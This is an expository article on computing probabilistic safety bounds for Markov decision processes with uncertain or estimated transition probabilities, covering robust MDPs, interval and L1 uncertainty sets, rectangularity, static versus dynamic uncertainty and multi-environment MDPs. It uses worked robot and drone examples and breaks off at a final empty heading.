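# Safety guarantees for Markov models with uncertain or learned transition probabilities

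## Markov models, unsafe outcomes and unknown probabilities

A Markov model describes a system that moves randomly between states. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action an agent takes there. Engineers use these models to calculate how likely an unsafe outcome is, such as an airbag failing to deploy in time or a robot driving into an obstacle. A probabilistic safety guarantee is an upper limit on such a probability. Probabilistic model checking, the branch of computer science that computes these limits, analyses the whole model rather than a sample of simulated runs.

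The computation normally assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that in practice they often are not. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the probabilities have to be estimated from data, and any such estimate can be wrong. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from the same problem. The question is how much of a safety guarantee still holds when it is based on estimated probabilities.

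### Chains, decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of actions available in each state and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the next state is drawn at random from the distribution for the current state and that action. Together, these distributions make up the transition model.

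A policy, also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary, is a rule that chooses the agent's action based on what the agent has observed so far. It may depend on the whole history and may use randomness. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain. The probability that a chain follows a particular finite path is the product of the transition probabilities along it.

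The unsafe-outcome probability is the probability that a run ever reaches a state designated as unsafe, or reaches one within a stated number of steps. In *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Kwiatkowska and Parker use the example of a robot on a grid of six squares, one of which is labelled "hazard". The probability of avoiding the hazard forever is one minus the probability of ever reaching it, so a method that computes the probability of reaching a set of states also gives the probability of avoiding them.

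### Computing the probability when the model is known

Take a delivery robot on the road. At each step it crashes with probability p = 0.01, finishes its delivery with probability q = 0.19, and otherwise, with probability 0.80, drives on. A crashed or finished robot stays as it is. Let x be the probability that a driving robot ever crashes. After one step it has crashed, or it has finished, or it is back where it started with the same x ahead of it:

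x = p · 1 + q · 0 + (1 − p − q) · x

Solving for x gives p/(p + q) = 0.01/0.20 = 0.05. This is five times the risk of a single step, because the robot drives for five steps on average. The probability within n steps is 0.05 · (1 − 0.8ⁿ), or about 0.034 after five steps and 0.045 after ten.

A larger chain has one such linear equation per state. Unsafe states get the value 1, states from which no path leads to an unsafe state get 0, and every other state gets the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. The zeros have to be set explicitly because the averaging equation for the finished robot would be x = x, which any number satisfies.

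In an MDP the agent wants the value to be as small as possible, so a minimum over actions enters the equation. Value iteration solves it by repetition. Start with x₀(s) = 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, keep the unsafe states at 1, and for every other state s compute

xₙ₊₁(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₙ(s′)

where the sum runs over next states s′. After n rounds, xₙ(s) is the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from s within n steps, and as n grows it converges to the lowest probability of ever reaching one.

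Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, describe a system with two ways to attempt a task. A cautious procedure succeeds with probability 0.3, fails permanently with probability 0.1 and otherwise starts over. A risky one succeeds or fails with probability 0.5 each. An agent that always chooses the cautious procedure fails with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, by the same formula as for the robot, and no policy does better. This policy depends only on the current state, and Forejt and colleagues note that a best policy without memory or randomness always exists for this kind of objective. If the number of steps is limited, the agent may also need to count the steps taken.

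Programs usually stop value iteration when no value has changed by more than some threshold in the last round. Forejt and colleagues warn that this test does not guarantee that the result is within the threshold of the true answer. In the robot example, a threshold of 0.001 stops the calculation after twelve rounds at 0.0466, which is short of 0.05 by more than three times the threshold. The values rise towards the answer from below, so stopping early understates the risk, which is the wrong direction for a safety bound. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful version, which computes a falling upper value alongside the rising lower one and stops when the gap is small enough.

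In many papers, the agent maximises the probability of reaching a goal. Their formulas also work for minimising the probability of an unsafe outcome if "min" and "max" are exchanged. Subtracting the goal probability from 1 can overstate the probability of an unsafe outcome, because it counts as unsafe any run that continues forever without reaching the goal or an unsafe state.

### Chance and ignorance

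As Kwiatkowska and Parker put it, even an exact method gives a correct answer only with respect to the specified model. The figure 0.05 already expresses uncertainty about whether tomorrow's delivery will end in a crash. Not knowing whether p is 0.01 or 0.03 is a different kind of uncertainty.

*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard names for two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the system itself, and epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. For a car, the variation in speed when the same force is applied repeatedly is aleatoric. If the engineer knows only that the car's mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, the uncertainty about the mass is epistemic. Badings and colleagues see no logical justification for reasoning about the mass in probabilities without information about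 which masses are more likely. An MDP with poorly known transition probabilities has both kinds of uncertainty, because its transitions are random and the engineer doesn't know their probabilities well.

The distinction affects decisions as well as forecasts. Kueffner and colleagues imagine a player who must choose among several coins and wants heads. If the player knows each coin's bias, they can pick the best coin, though it may still land tails. Otherwise, they can't be sure which coin to pick or how likely a chosen coin is to land heads. Kueffner and colleagues call the analyst's knowledge "white box" when all the probabilities are known, "grey box" when only the support is known (the set of next states with non-zero probability for a given state and action), and "black box" when even the support is unknown.

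Running more simulations does not correct an error in an estimated p. Simulating a million deliveries gives a very precise crash rate for a robot with the estimated p, but the real robot's crash rate may differ. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, call the variation between runs internal variance and the variation due to estimated parameters parametric variance. Averaging over many runs reduces the internal variance but not the parametric variance.

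They measured the parametric part on the records of a mail-order firm with 1.72 million customers. They split the customers into 250 groups, each with about 657,000 observations, estimated a separate 64-state model from each group, and computed the long-run profit per customer. The full data gave $28.54. The 95% interval around the groups' estimates ran from $26.59 to $30.49, a spread of roughly 14% of the full-data figure. Crash probabilities come from the same kind of linear equations as long-run profit, and these data sets were far larger than most robots will ever supply. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004), a conference paper on the same firm, found that about 25 times as much data reduced the relative error only from 6.4% to 2.9%.

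### Why plugging in estimates gives no guarantee

The obvious procedure is to estimate the transition probabilities from observed frequencies and run the standard computation on those estimates. Suppose an engineer records 100 driving steps of the robot, whose true crash probability per step, p, is 0.01. The record contains no crash with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimate of p is then zero, and so is the computed probability of ever crashing. The record contains two crashes with probability of about 18%, and if it also contains 19 finished deliveries, the computed probability of ever crashing is 2/21, or 0.095. The true probability is 0.05. The engineer can't tell from the output whether the computed value is too low or too high, or by how much.

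Optimisation makes this worse because it favours actions whose estimated values are too high. Mannor and colleagues show this with two actions of equal true value, where the higher estimate is, on average, too high. Suppose the robot has ten routes, each with a crash probability of 0.01 per step, and the engineer records 100 steps on each. The probability that at least one route shows no crash is about 99%, in which case the optimiser picks such a route and estimates its crash probability as zero.

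Mannor and colleagues suggest choosing the policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on another. This removes the optimistic bias that comes from using the same data for both, but the second evaluation still has sampling error, so the engineer is left with a point estimate and no stated margin of error. The chosen policy may also still be a poor one. Badings and colleagues add that optimal policies are usually very sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities.

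### The form of the guarantee: λ and δ

What the engineer needs is a statement with two numbers in it: with confidence 1 − δ over the data, the unsafe-outcome probability is at most λ. Written out,

Pr over the draw of the data [unsafe-outcome probability of the true system ≤ λ] ≥ 1 − δ

The true probability is fixed but unknown. The bound λ varies with the data from which the procedure computes it.

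*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a simple example from software reliability, in which a protection system survives 4,602 test demands without failure. This supports the claim, with 99% confidence, that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. A system that failed with probability 0.001 would survive that many demands with probability 0.999⁴⁶⁰², or about 0.01, and a worse system would be even less likely to survive them. The same test record supports a bound of 0.0005 at 90% confidence, or 0.002 at 99.99%, so a value of λ means very little without its δ. These figures assume that the test demands are representative of real use and that the testers notice every failure.

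λ and δ measure different things. λ concerns runs of the system: if λ is 0.05, then out of 1,000 deliveries one should expect at most 50 crashes. δ concerns data sets. If 100 teams each collected their own data and computed their own bound with δ = 0.01, about one of them at most would be expected to end up with a bound that is too low. For that team the error does not strike one delivery in a hundred. It affects every delivery, and the true crash rate may lie anywhere above the bound.

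In at least one setting, the sum of the two is close to the correct figure for total risk. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an assessor who believes with probability 1 − x that a system's failure probability is below y. In the worst case, the system fails on every demand if the assessor is wrong. The probability of failure on one randomly selected demand is then at most (1 − x)y + x, which equals x + y − xy. With y = 0.001 and x = 0.01, this is about 0.011, eleven times the claimed failure rate, and almost all of it comes from the assessor's doubt, x. To reduce the total to 0.001 with a claim of y = 0.0001, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in the claim.

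This formula does not justify using the sum in general, for two reasons. First, x is a degree of belief about this particular system, whereas δ is the error rate of a statistical procedure over repeated draws of data, and converting one into the other requires a prior. Second, the formula covers only a single demand. Over 1,000 demands, the same numbers give an average of about 11 failures, but in the formula's worst case that average combines a 99% chance of about one failure with a 1% chance of 1,000. The sum does not distinguish between these two situations, although an operator would plan for them differently.

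The question arose in the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its computer-based protection system originally had to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, which a review of the wider plant had shown to be sufficient. Bishop and colleagues complain that nobody stated how much confidence was required or how to handle the remaining doubt.

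A closely related form is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which means that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the reported value v is within ε of the true value. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. A PAC guarantee also gives a safety bound, λ = v + ε. In general, neither form can reach δ = 0 from a finite number of random samples. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 400 times in 1,000 tosses. Its bias probably lies between 0.3 and 0.5, but a coin with a bias outside that range could have produced the same result by luck.

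Getting from data to λ takes four steps. The first is to *represent* the uncertainty by replacing the single transition model with an uncertainty set of possible models, which turns the MDP into a robust MDP. The second is to *bound* the unsafe-outcome probability by assuming that an imagined opponent, called nature, picks the worst model in the set, and to find the policy that minimizes this worst case. Robust value iteration does this by adding a maximum over models to the update above. The third is to *estimate* the set from observed transitions, for instance using confidence intervals, so that it contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. The fourth is to *propagate* the remaining error in the transition probabilities to the final number. If the set contains the true model, the true unsafe-outcome probability is no higher than the worst case over the set, so λ is a valid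 bound with probability at least 1 − δ. In the robot's case, if the data confine p to at most 0.02 and q to at least 0.15, the worst case is 0.02/0.17, and λ is about 0.12.

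## Describing a set of possible transition models

The robot's bound of 0.12 rested on ranges for its crash and finishing probabilities. Computer scientists have worked with such ranges since 1991, when Jonsson and Larsen attached intervals to the transitions of a Markov chain so that one specification could cover many concrete systems. Givan, Leach and Dean extended the idea to decision processes in 2000, calling them bounded-parameter MDPs. In 2005, Iyengar allowed far more general sets of transition probabilities and looked for the policy with the best worst case. Nilim and El Ghaoui independently did the same that year in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, dates this problem back to 1973.

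### Nature as an opponent

Suilen and colleagues describe a robust MDP as a game. In state s the agent picks an action a, and play moves to an extra state labelled (s, a). There nature picks a distribution from the uncertainty set, and chance determines the next state. The game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one side gains the other loses. With U for the uncertainty set, the agent wants a policy that attains

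min over policies π of max over models P in U of Pr(reach an unsafe state | π, P)

Nobody has to believe that the environment is hostile. Nature is only a device for taking the maximum.

How much harm nature can do depends on whether its choice at one state restricts its choice at another, whether it sees the agent's action before choosing, and whether the uncertainty is static or dynamic. Under static uncertainty, nature must repeat its earlier choice when a run returns to the same state and action, while under dynamic uncertainty it may choose again.

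### Intervals and L1 balls

An interval MDP has a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every transition. For one state s and action a, the possible distributions are

{ P(· | s, a) : l(s, a, s′) ≤ P(s′ | s, a) ≤ u(s, a, s′) for every s′, and Σ P(s′ | s, a) = 1 }

Because the probabilities must sum to one, they cannot be chosen independently from their intervals. Suppose the robot's crash probability lies between 0.005 and 0.02, its finishing probability between 0.15 and 0.25, and its probability of driving on between 0.73 and 0.845. The three probabilities cannot all equal their upper bounds, because those bounds sum to 1.115. The set contains a distribution only if the lower bounds sum to at most one and the upper bounds to at least one.

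The third interval, for driving on, adds no information here because its ends, 1 − 0.02 − 0.25 and 1 − 0.005 − 0.15, follow from the other two intervals. If the engineer knew enough to narrow it to between 0.78 and 0.82, a crash probability of 0.02 could no longer be combined with a finishing probability of 0.15, since that leaves 0.83 for driving on. The worst case would then fall from 0.02/0.17, or 0.118, to 0.02/0.18, or 0.111.

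An L1 ball starts from an estimated distribution P̃ and limits the total error:

{ P(· | s, a) : Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̃(s′ | s, a)| ≤ d(s, a), with P(s′ | s, a) ≥ 0 and Σ P(s′ | s, a) = 1 }

Nature can raise the probability of one next state only by lowering that of another, so each unit of probability it moves counts twice toward the distance from the estimate. The robot's estimate is 0.01 for crashing, 0.19 for finishing and 0.80 for driving on. With a radius d of 0.02, nature can move at most 0.01. Moving it from finishing to crashing does the most harm, and gives a worst-case probability of eventually crashing of 0.02/0.20, or 0.10.

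Intervals cannot express a limit on the total error. For example, if four next states each have an estimated probability of 0.25 with a margin of 0.05 either way, two of the probabilities can rise to 0.30 while the other two fall to 0.20, moving a total of 0.10 in probability. An L1 ball of radius 0.10 also lets any single probability change by up to 0.05, but it limits the total probability moved to 0.05.

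The ball's weakness is that it uses a single radius for common and rare outcomes alike. To contain every distribution that the robot's intervals allow, a ball around the estimate needs a radius of 0.14, mostly because the finishing probability is so uncertain. That ball also contains a distribution with a crash probability of 0.08 and a finishing probability of 0.12, which raises the worst case to 0.40. Weighting the distance can reduce this problem, because an error in the crash probability can then count for more than an error elsewhere. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives an efficient algorithm that also works for weighted L1 distances.

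Other sets use the Euclidean distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, note that intervals and L1 balls can both be rewritten as polytopes, sets bounded by finitely many linear inequalities, without a large increase in size. Results about polytopes therefore apply to both.

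### Rectangularity

Intervals and balls that are defined separately for each state and action cannot express dependencies between the transition probabilities of different states or actions. Whether such dependencies exist affects the computation more than the choice between intervals and balls does.

Suppose a robot leaves its depot by the main road or by a side street, and both lead to a bridge. Let m, s and b be the probabilities of a crash on the main road, the side street and the bridge, each between 0.01 and 0.04.

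- If nothing else is known, nature can choose m, s and b independently. The uncertainty set is rectangular per state-action pair, or (s,a)-rectangular: it is the product of one set for each state and action.
- Suppose a convoy of trucks is using either the main road or the side street, in unknown proportions, so that m + s = 0.05. Both numbers belong to actions at the depot, and b is still free. The set is rectangular per state, or s-rectangular: it is a product of one set for each state, but no longer of one for each action.
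- If instead the convoy divides its time between the main road and the bridge, then m + b = 0.05. This ties together two different states, and the set is non-rectangular.

Grand-Clément gives a test for whether a set of models is rectangular per state. The set passes if combining any two of its models, using the probabilities of one at some states and those of the other at the rest, always produces a model in the set. The last example fails the test because combining m = 0.04 from one model with b = 0.04 from another breaks the rule that m and b sum to 0.05.

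Under rectangularity, we can find the worst-case model one state at a time, just as we can find the best actions in an ordinary MDP. For a fixed policy that uses only the current state, finding the worst-case model means solving an ordinary MDP whose actions are the distributions nature may choose.

### Which policies suffice, and when evaluation becomes hard

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) worked out what each structure requires of the agent and of the computer. The table gives their results as Suilen and colleagues report them. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly on all instances.

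| Uncertainty set | Rectangularity | Policy that suffices | Computing a policy's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Per state-action pair | Current state only, no randomness | Polynomial time |
| Convex | Per state | Current state only, may need randomness | Polynomial time |
| Convex | None | May need history and randomness | NP-hard |
| Non-convex | Per state-action pair | Current state only, no randomness | NP-hard |
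| Non-convex | Per state | May need history and randomness | NP-hard |
| Non-convex | None | May need history and randomness | NP-hard |

These results assume static uncertainty and discounted reward, in which a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ for some γ below 1. The probability of an unsafe outcome is not discounted. According to Suilen and colleagues, the results usually extend straightforwardly to undiscounted objectives like this one if all models in the set have the same support.

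History helps because the agent can learn from it. In an example of Grand-Clément's, the agent repeatedly returns to a junction with two turnings. One always leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Without memory, it can do no better than toss a coin at every visit, whereas with memory it can toss a coin once, see where it ends up, and take the good turning from then on. With γ = 0.9, the worst-case total reward is about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it.

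This uncertainty set contains just two models, so it is not convex. The smallest convex set that contains both also includes a model in which either turning leads to the good state half the time. If nature picks that model, the policy with memory has nothing to learn and also gets only 2.4. When a set is convex and rectangular per state, nature can always choose a model against which memory doesn't help.

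The non-rectangular case is hard because of the links between states. Grand-Clément adapts a proof based on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. The proof turns the network into a Markov chain with unknown probabilities, in which the agent has no choices and receives a reward each time the chain visits the starting node. Nature chooses the probabilities to make those visits as rare as possible. The probabilities leaving each node must sum to one, as always, but the uncertainty set also requires the probabilities entering each node to sum to one. This extra rule makes the set non-rectangular because it ties together transitions that leave different nodes. Without it, nature could avoid the starting node wherever the network allows. The rule prevents the average time between visits from exceeding the number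 of nodes, and nature attains the lowest possible reward only if a complete round trip exists. An algorithm that computed the worst case quickly would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

Problems with non-convex rectangular sets are NP-hard in general, but some instances are easy. Nature only has to optimise a linear function at each state, so replacing the set with its convex hull makes no difference for a policy that uses only the current state. For example, a short list of candidate distributions for each state and action is non-convex, but a program can try them all. The difficulty arises when the set's description is so complicated that even the optimisation at a single state is hard.

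Many earlier polynomial-time results counted the steps to an approximate answer, with the precision and the discount factor held fixed. Suilen and Pérez proved that for polytopes rectangular per state-action pair, a program can compute the exact worst case of a memoryless policy in polynomial time. Deciding whether any policy meets a given threshold is harder. They placed that problem in NP, meaning a program can quickly check a proposed solution, and showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also settle a long-standing open question about parity games, a type of infinite game on a graph.

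For sets that are rectangular only per state, the upper bound is the larger class PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. One complication is that the best policy can require probabilities that no fraction expresses exactly, so a program that works with fractions can only approximate it. In an example from Grand-Clément, a robust MDP with two states, two actions and a discount factor of one half, the best policy takes one of the actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

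### Whether nature sees the agent's action

The table's entry for convex sets that are rectangular per state also depends on the assumption that nature does not see the agent's latest action before choosing. Suilen and colleagues say this assumption is often left implicit, and they illustrate its effect with a single decision. Action a yields 50 with probability x and 100 otherwise, while action b yields 100 with probability x and 50 otherwise. The unknown x lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and is the same for both actions.

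If nature sees the action, it chooses x = 0.9 for a and x = 0.1 for b. With either action, the agent expects 0.9 · 50 + 0.1 · 100 = 55. If nature must choose x without seeing the action, its best choice is x = 0.5, and the agent expects 75.

This becomes a safety problem if the payoff of 50 is replaced by a crash and the payoff of 100 by a safe arrival. The lowest worst-case crash probability is 0.9 if nature sees the action and 0.5 if it does not. To reach 0.5, the agent has to choose between a and b by tossing a fair coin, so that the crash probability is x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2 for every x. If the controller always takes action a, the worst-case crash probability is 0.9 even when nature cannot see the action, because nature knows the policy and would set x to 0.9.

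The right assumption depends on what x stands for. If x is a fixed property of the road surface, it cannot depend on a coin toss inside the controller, and 0.5 is a valid bound. If x describes other drivers, who see which way the robot turns before they respond, the engineer should let nature see the action. The link between a and b then has no effect, and the set behaves as if it were rectangular per state-action pair. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes the information available to each side in the model's definition.

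### Replacing a linked set with a rectangular one

When the true uncertainty set is non-rectangular, an engineer can still use the fast methods by enlarging the set, usually to its rectangular hull. The hull allows every combination of the transition probabilities that the original set permits at each state. Because the hull contains every model in the original set, the worst case for any policy over the hull is an upper bound on its worst case over the original set.

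The bound from the hull may be far too high. In the earlier example, the convoy divides its time between the main road and the bridge, so m + b = 0.05. A robot that takes both crashes with probability m + (1 − m)(0.05 − m), which is at most 0.0496 for m between 0.01 and 0.04. The hull leaves out the constraint m + b = 0.05, so m and b can both be 0.04, even though the convoy cannot be in both places at once. The bound is then 0.04 + 0.96 · 0.04, or about 0.078.

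The enlarged set can also lead the agent to a worse decision. Suppose a ring road avoids the bridge and has a known crash probability of 0.06. An agent that uses the hull chooses the ring road, since 0.06 is less than the hull's bound of 0.078 for the main road. The resulting bound of 0.06 is correct, but the main road is safer under every model in the original set.

Dropping a link weakens the guarantee when a value that is bad for the agent at one state is good for it at another. If the convoy travelled with the robot, so that m and b were equal, the worst model in the original set would already have both at 0.04, and the hull would give the same guarantee.

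Standard value iteration enlarges the set in this way even if the engineer does not intend it, because each update picks the worst-case transition probabilities for one state without checking whether the set allows them together with those picked for other states. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that value iteration on a non-rectangular set returns the optimal value for the hull, and that the resulting policy may perform poorly on new data.

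Grand-Clément proves that, for a convex set, the state-by-state calculation gives the exact answer for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is rectangular per state. Particular problems with linked transitions may still be tractable, because the theorem is about exactness across all these choices. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies weaker forms of rectangularity, including one in which the transitions of some states are related while those of the others are independent.

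## Whether unknown probabilities stay fixed or can change

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) uses a drone to explain static and dynamic uncertainty. A dented rotor blade makes the drone drift sideways with some probability at each step. This probability may be unknown, but it stays the same throughout the flight, so the uncertainty is static. Wind also makes a drone drift, but its effect can change during the flight, so this uncertainty is dynamic.

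Under static uncertainty, a single transition model from the uncertainty set governs the whole run. Under dynamic uncertainty, the model can change within that set at every step, and the change may depend on everything that has happened so far. The same probability interval could describe the effect of a dented blade, which stays the same during a run, or of wind, which can vary from step to step, so the interval alone does not determine the worst case.

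### An accident that depends on two steps

Suppose the drone is flying beside a wall and drifts with probability x at each step, where x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. After a drift, the controller steers hard the other way. If the drone drifts again at the next step, the two movements cancel out, but if it doesn't, it hits the wall. An accident therefore happens only if the drone drifts at step one and not at step two.

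If a dented blade causes the drift, x is the same at both steps and the accident probability is x(1 − x). Raising x makes the first event more likely but the second less likely, so the accident probability is highest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.25. If wind causes the drift, x can be 0.9 at step one and 0.1 at step two, which raises the highest accident probability to 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81. This is more than three times the maximum for a fixed x, although the interval is the same.

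### When the difference does not matter

For many problems, static and dynamic uncertainty give the same worst case. Iyengar proved this in 2005 for uncertainty sets that are rectangular per state-action pair. According to Bovy and colleagues, his result covers discounted reward and reward over a finite number of steps. *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains* (Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska, 2013) proves the same for the probability of reaching a given set of states, such as unsafe states, in a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are given as intervals.

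They prove this in two steps. First, nature can keep the same choice even when it is allowed to change it, so the dynamic worst case is at least as bad as the static one. For the other direction, suppose the agent's policy depends only on the current state. As before, nature then faces an ordinary MDP, where a best policy needs no memory, so it has a best strategy that picks the same distribution every time the run returns to a state. This is the same as choosing a single model at the start, which static uncertainty also allows, so the static worst case is at least as bad as the dynamic one.

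Rectangularity ensures that this single model belongs to the uncertainty set. If the set instead links different states, nature's best choices at those states may be incompatible, as in the earlier example where the convoy could not be on the main road and the bridge at once.

At each step, the delivery robot crashes with probability at most 0.02 and finishes with probability at least 0.15. If it does neither, it returns to the same state, so the worst choice of probabilities is the same at every step. The bound of 0.12 therefore holds whether the two probabilities are fixed or change from step to step within their ranges.

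*Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) proves the agreement in a different way. The proof starts with a chain that may use different distributions on different visits to a state, and turns it step by step into one that uses the same distribution on every visit, without increasing the probability of reaching the target. In *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Suilen (2025) extends Iyengar's result to reaching a set of states in robust MDPs, under the common assumption that nature uses no memory.

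### What makes the two worst cases differ

These results don't cover the drone beside the wall because the same x applies in two states of the model, "flying normally" and "just drifted". The worst case would combine a high x in one state with a low x in the other. If the two states had separate unknown probabilities, each between 0.1 and 0.9, the static worst case would also be 0.81, with the probabilities fixed at 0.9 and 0.1 before the flight. Allowing x to change has the same effect as using the rectangular hull, which drops the link between the two states.

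A deadline can create such a link even when every state has its own unknown probability. Suppose a drone reaches a junction after either one step or two, each with probability 0.5. At the junction, it drifts with probability x, again between 0.1 and 0.9. If it drifts, it crashes two steps after the junction. If it doesn't, it crashes one step after the junction with probability 0.5 and otherwise lands safely. The engineer wants the probability of a crash within three steps of the start.

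A drone that arrives early has two steps left, so both kinds of crash count, and their total probability is x + (1 − x)/2. This is highest, at 0.95, when x = 0.9. A drone that arrives late has only one step left, so only the quick crash counts, with probability (1 − x)/2. This is highest, at 0.45, when x = 0.1. If x can depend on when the drone arrives, the worst-case overall crash probability is the average of 0.95 and 0.45, or 0.70. If x is fixed, the overall probability is 0.50 for every value of x. Without the deadline, both kinds of crash always count, and the worst case is 0.95 under either assumption.

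A program handles a deadline by, in effect, adding a step counter to the state, which creates several copies of the junction. If x is fixed, all the copies share it, so Iyengar's result for a finite number of steps applies only if the probabilities at different steps count as separate unknowns. Not every deadline makes a difference. For the delivery robot, the worst choice is a high crash probability and a low finishing probability, however many steps remain.

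Properties that depend on the order of events also require extra copies of states, because the model must record which events have already occurred. In *LTL Model Checking of Interval Markov Chains*, Benedikt, Lenhardt and Worrell study this problem with fixed probabilities and look for the values that make a given pattern of events most likely. Similarly, if an agent with memory behaves differently on its second visit to a state, nature's best choice of probability there may also be different.

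### Two readings of interval Markov chains

Computer scientists noticed the ambiguity in Markov chains whose transition probabilities are given as intervals, where no agent chooses actions. Jonsson and Larsen assumed that the unknown probabilities were fixed. Kozine and Utkin, who introduced the same model independently, let them change at every step. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2006), in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties*, called the fixed reading an "uncertain Markov chain" and the changing one an "interval Markov decision process". The second name can be confusing, because "interval MDP" now usually means any MDP with bounds on its probabilities, whether they are fixed or can change.

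Sen and colleagues give the example of a system that sends messages over an unreliable channel. The loss rate may depend on which channel the system ends up using, or it may vary over time for reasons nobody fully understands.

They studied requirements written in PCTL, a logic for statements such as "the robot crashes with probability at most 0.05". They found that the two readings can give different answers as soon as a requirement contains two such statements. For example, suppose a robot slips to the left with probability x and to the right with probability 1 − x, where x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The requirement is that either it slips left with probability at most 0.5 or it slips right with probability at most 0.5. Every fixed x satisfies this, because x and 1 − x can't both be above 0.5. If x can change, each statement is tested against its own worst case, which is 0.9 for both, so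 the requirement fails.

Requirements are easier to check when the unknown probabilities can change than when they stay fixed. Chen and colleagues showed that an algorithm can check any PCTL requirement in polynomial time if the probabilities can change. A state's intervals can allow exponentially many extreme distributions, and each one adds a constraint to the linear program that computes the probabilities. Their method avoids listing all the constraints by repeatedly proposing a solution and finding a constraint that it violates, which only requires searching for the worst distribution at each state.

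If the transition probabilities are unknown but fixed, they multiply other unknowns in the constraints, which are therefore no longer linear. Sen and colleagues proved that checking PCTL requirements is then NP-hard but possible with a polynomial amount of memory. Chen and colleagues showed that this checking problem is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number. The square-root problem had been open since 1976, and when they wrote, nobody had shown that it was even in NP.

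The basic safety question is how likely the system is to reach an unsafe state. The worst-case probability is the same whether the unknown transition probabilities stay fixed or can change, so the polynomial-time method for changing probabilities also gives the exact worst case for fixed ones.

### A list of candidate models

Sometimes the engineer can list the possible models. If one of a drone's four rotors is damaged but nobody knows which, there are four candidates, and exactly one is true. Raskin and Sankur's *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) represents such candidates as a multi-environment MDP, which is a finite set of MDPs, called environments, with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The environment is fixed before the run and stays the same throughout, but the agent doesn't see which one it is.

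Suilen and colleagues classify these models as robust MDPs with static uncertainty and an uncertainty set that is generally neither convex nor rectangular. The agent may therefore need both memory and randomness. Memory lets it learn which environment it is in, as in the earlier example of the two turnings.

*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) illustrates this with a card game. A deck contains three cards, two of one type and one of another. A player draws a card, looks at it, puts it back and shuffles. After a set number of draws, the player has to name the type with two copies. Here, a wrong answer is the unsafe outcome. Without any draws, a player who always gives the same answer is wrong with probability 1 in the worst case, and one who tosses a coin is wrong with probability 0.5. Naming the type seen most often reduces the probability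 of a wrong answer to 0.33 after one draw, 0.26 after three and 0.14 after nine.

If nature could swap the deck at any time, the player would learn nothing from the draws about the deck that decides whether the answer is right. The worst case would stay at 0.5 or higher however often the player drew.

The risk in the three-card game approaches zero but never reaches it, since an unlucky series of draws is always possible. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, contrast this game with a standard deck missing one card. A player who may keep drawing can wait until all 51 remaining cards have appeared and then name the missing one with certainty. Each new card rules out one environment, whereas a draw in the three-card game only makes one environment more likely.

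Learning helps here because the best action depends on which environment the agent is in. But when each state and action has its own probability intervals, one fixed model can be the worst for the agent in every state at once, and even an agent that knew this model could not lower the risk.

Bordais and Raskin use Bayes' rule to track what the agent has learned. For example, if the player initially gives a probability of 3/4 to the deck with two cards of type 2, drawing a card of that type raises it to 6/7, and drawing the other type lowers it to 3/5. The updated probabilities depend on the initial ones, which the engineer may be unable to justify. However, Bordais and Raskin prove that the lowest worst-case risk an agent can guarantee equals its lowest average risk under the least favourable initial probabilities. An algorithm that computes the lowest average risk can therefore also compute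 the lowest worst-case risk by searching over initial probabilities.

### How hard multi-environment MDPs are to solve

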